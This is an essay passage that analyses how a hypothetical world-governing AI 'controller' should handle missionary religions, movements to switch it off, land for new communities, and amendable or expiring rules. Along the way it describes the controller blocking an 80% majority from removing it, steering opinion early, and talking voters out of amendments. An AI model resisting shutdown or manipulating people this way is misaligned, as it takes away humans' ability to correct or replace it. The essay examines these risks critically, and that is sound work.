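Nozick's framework would allow this. He distinguishes missionaries, who hope to persuade everyone to live as they do, from imperialists, who are willing to force them. Bader notes that even imperialists may have their own community, as long as they don't force anyone else to live by its rules. The Archipelago would let a community refuse the religion's broadcasts, but not let it stop its members from moving somewhere they could hear them. Ramsahoye would consider the result a monocultural takeover, and he wants to contain cultures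 that seek one. If defences against them fail, he thinks it may be necessary to exclude or even eliminate them. That would be an alarming power to give a controller, especially over people who have only tried to persuade others.

A controller committed to minimal stability could let a missionary religion grow unless somebody took up arms over it. One committed to social peace would also have to decide when pressure to convert becomes coercion, because some people will convert to get a job when nine out of ten employers are believers. One committed to value stability would have to stop the missionaries while they were still a small group.

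Allowing the religion to win seems right if its converts are free to change their minds and have somewhere else to go if they leave. The controller could keep some land in reserve, maintain a neutral city like UniGov's capital, and make the records of older cultures available to anyone who wants to revive them. This would keep other ways of life possible without forcing anyone to adopt them.

### A movement against the frame

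Suppose a peaceful movement has persuaded 80% of humanity to support switching off the controller and replacing it with a treaty between armed nations.

Under minimal stability, the controller could let people campaign for this but couldn't let them succeed, because it has promised that no rival can overthrow it. Under social peace, it would also have to stop any protests that became serious unrest, which might include the general strikes and blockades that peaceful movements often rely on. Under value stability, 80% support would already be a failure, so it would have to influence people's opinions much earlier.

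Even the most generous fixed framework has this limit. Bader explains that people in Nozick's framework can choose their community but not the framework itself, so any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer another. The only way to avoid this is to have no framework, which would disappoint everyone who wants one and leave nobody to stop an invasion. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is more willing to accept that. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he thinks people could achieve Nozick's utopia only outside the state.

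Nozick saw the problem and still thought the framework should always remain voluntary. He argued that the fixed part is very general and leaves room for a huge variety of lives. His later view was similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes a 2001 book in which he says a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights not to have certain things done to you.

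Some constitutions also contain permanent rules, and many people live happily under them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy, which suggests that a short list of permanent rules could be acceptable elsewhere too. Permanence also matters for rules meant to protect a minority, because they are not much use if a majority can repeal them whenever it likes.

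But people can break a constitution if enough of them want to. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, could change only with the agreement of all thirteen states. In 1787 a convention ignored that requirement and proposed a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had accepted it. Rhode Island had refused even to send delegates. An AI controller enforcing the old rule would have let Rhode Island block the new constitution indefinitely. A controller's permanent rules are therefore more dangerous than the same rules in a constitution, which is a reason to have very few of them.

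### A people without land

The 500 founders of a new culture need a place where they can raise their children in their own language, farm together and keep cars out. In Alexander's story, ships solve this problem, but he admits that the real world has no large unsettled frontier. Ramsahoye similarly complains that today's states own nearly all the land, and says that charter cities (new cities with their own special laws) come closest to a solution.

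Some people have tried smaller versions. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought about 200 people together for two months in Montenegro, in a "popup city" called Zuzalu. *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) calls it a success as an experiment, but says it left open what should happen next. Two months is also too short to raise a child in a new language.

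For minimal stability, the controller would only have to stop the founders from seizing land by force and stop others from driving them off land they had bought. Poor founders might never get any land. Social peace would require fair rules for buying and sharing land, since squatting and evictions can easily lead to unrest. For value stability, the controller would probably inspect the new culture's beliefs before giving it any land.

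A land reserve for new communities could help, but it might run out. Suppose the controller sets aside 10,000 plots and 100 new communities apply each year. If communities keep their plots forever, the reserve will be gone in a century. If each plot returns when its community breaks up, and communities last 50 years on average, only about 5,000 plots will be in use at any time. But if they last 200 years on average, they will eventually need 20,000. The reserve works best if most new cultures fail, which conflicts with the controller's aim of protecting cultures.

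### Rules that can change

A controller could make its rules less rigid by letting people amend them, letting some expire, or agreeing to hand over power. Forethought's idea of "endorsed sources of change" would allow all three. Each makes the rules more responsive to people's wishes, but also gives people a way to misuse them.

Amendments should be difficult enough that a brief panic can't remove the ban on armies. The controller could require two worldwide votes, 30 years apart. If a panic would produce the necessary majority in one vote out of 20, the chance of its happening in both is 1 in 400, assuming the votes are independent. An amendment with lasting support would pass both times. However, people would also have to wait 30 years for a good reform, and some of those who voted for it would die before it took effect.

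Amendments could also let the missionary faith take over permanently. Once its members were a large enough majority, they could vote to abolish the right to leave, and the controller would enforce their decision. The right to leave should therefore be at least as hard to repeal as the ban on armies, while rules about schools, media and land could be much easier to change. Nozick suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other. A controller could do this with the rules that are easier to change, which would provide some of the comparisons that a world government otherwise lacks.

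If the controller has taught the voters since childhood and they ask it how to vote, it could talk them out of almost any amendment without breaking a rule. To prevent this, it would have to stay out of the campaign, and people would need other sources of advice.

Letting fixed rules expire protects later generations from their ancestors' mistakes. The United States Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment that would allow an earlier ban. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed. If the restriction had been permanent and an AI controller had enforced it, the trade might have gone on far longer.

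However, expiry is dangerous for rules that keep people disarmed. If the ban on armies lapses after 200 years unless two-thirds of voters renew it, just over a third can end it. People who expect it to lapse have a reason to start preparing for war by year 190, and their neighbours have a reason to start by year 189. A safer design would let rules about schools and land expire, but keep the ban on armies until people vote to change it.

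The controller could also step down altogether. Goertzel's AI Nanny has to give up control within 200 years, and MacAskill notes that his waystation might not need to last long, because superintelligent AI could greatly speed up people's reflection. Nobody could force a controller to leave, but the methods that might let an institution keep one goal for a million years should also work if that goal is to retire on time. Choosing a successor is harder. If human governments took over, they could build armies again, and Goertzel's choice, a more intelligent AI, might be even harder for people to remove.
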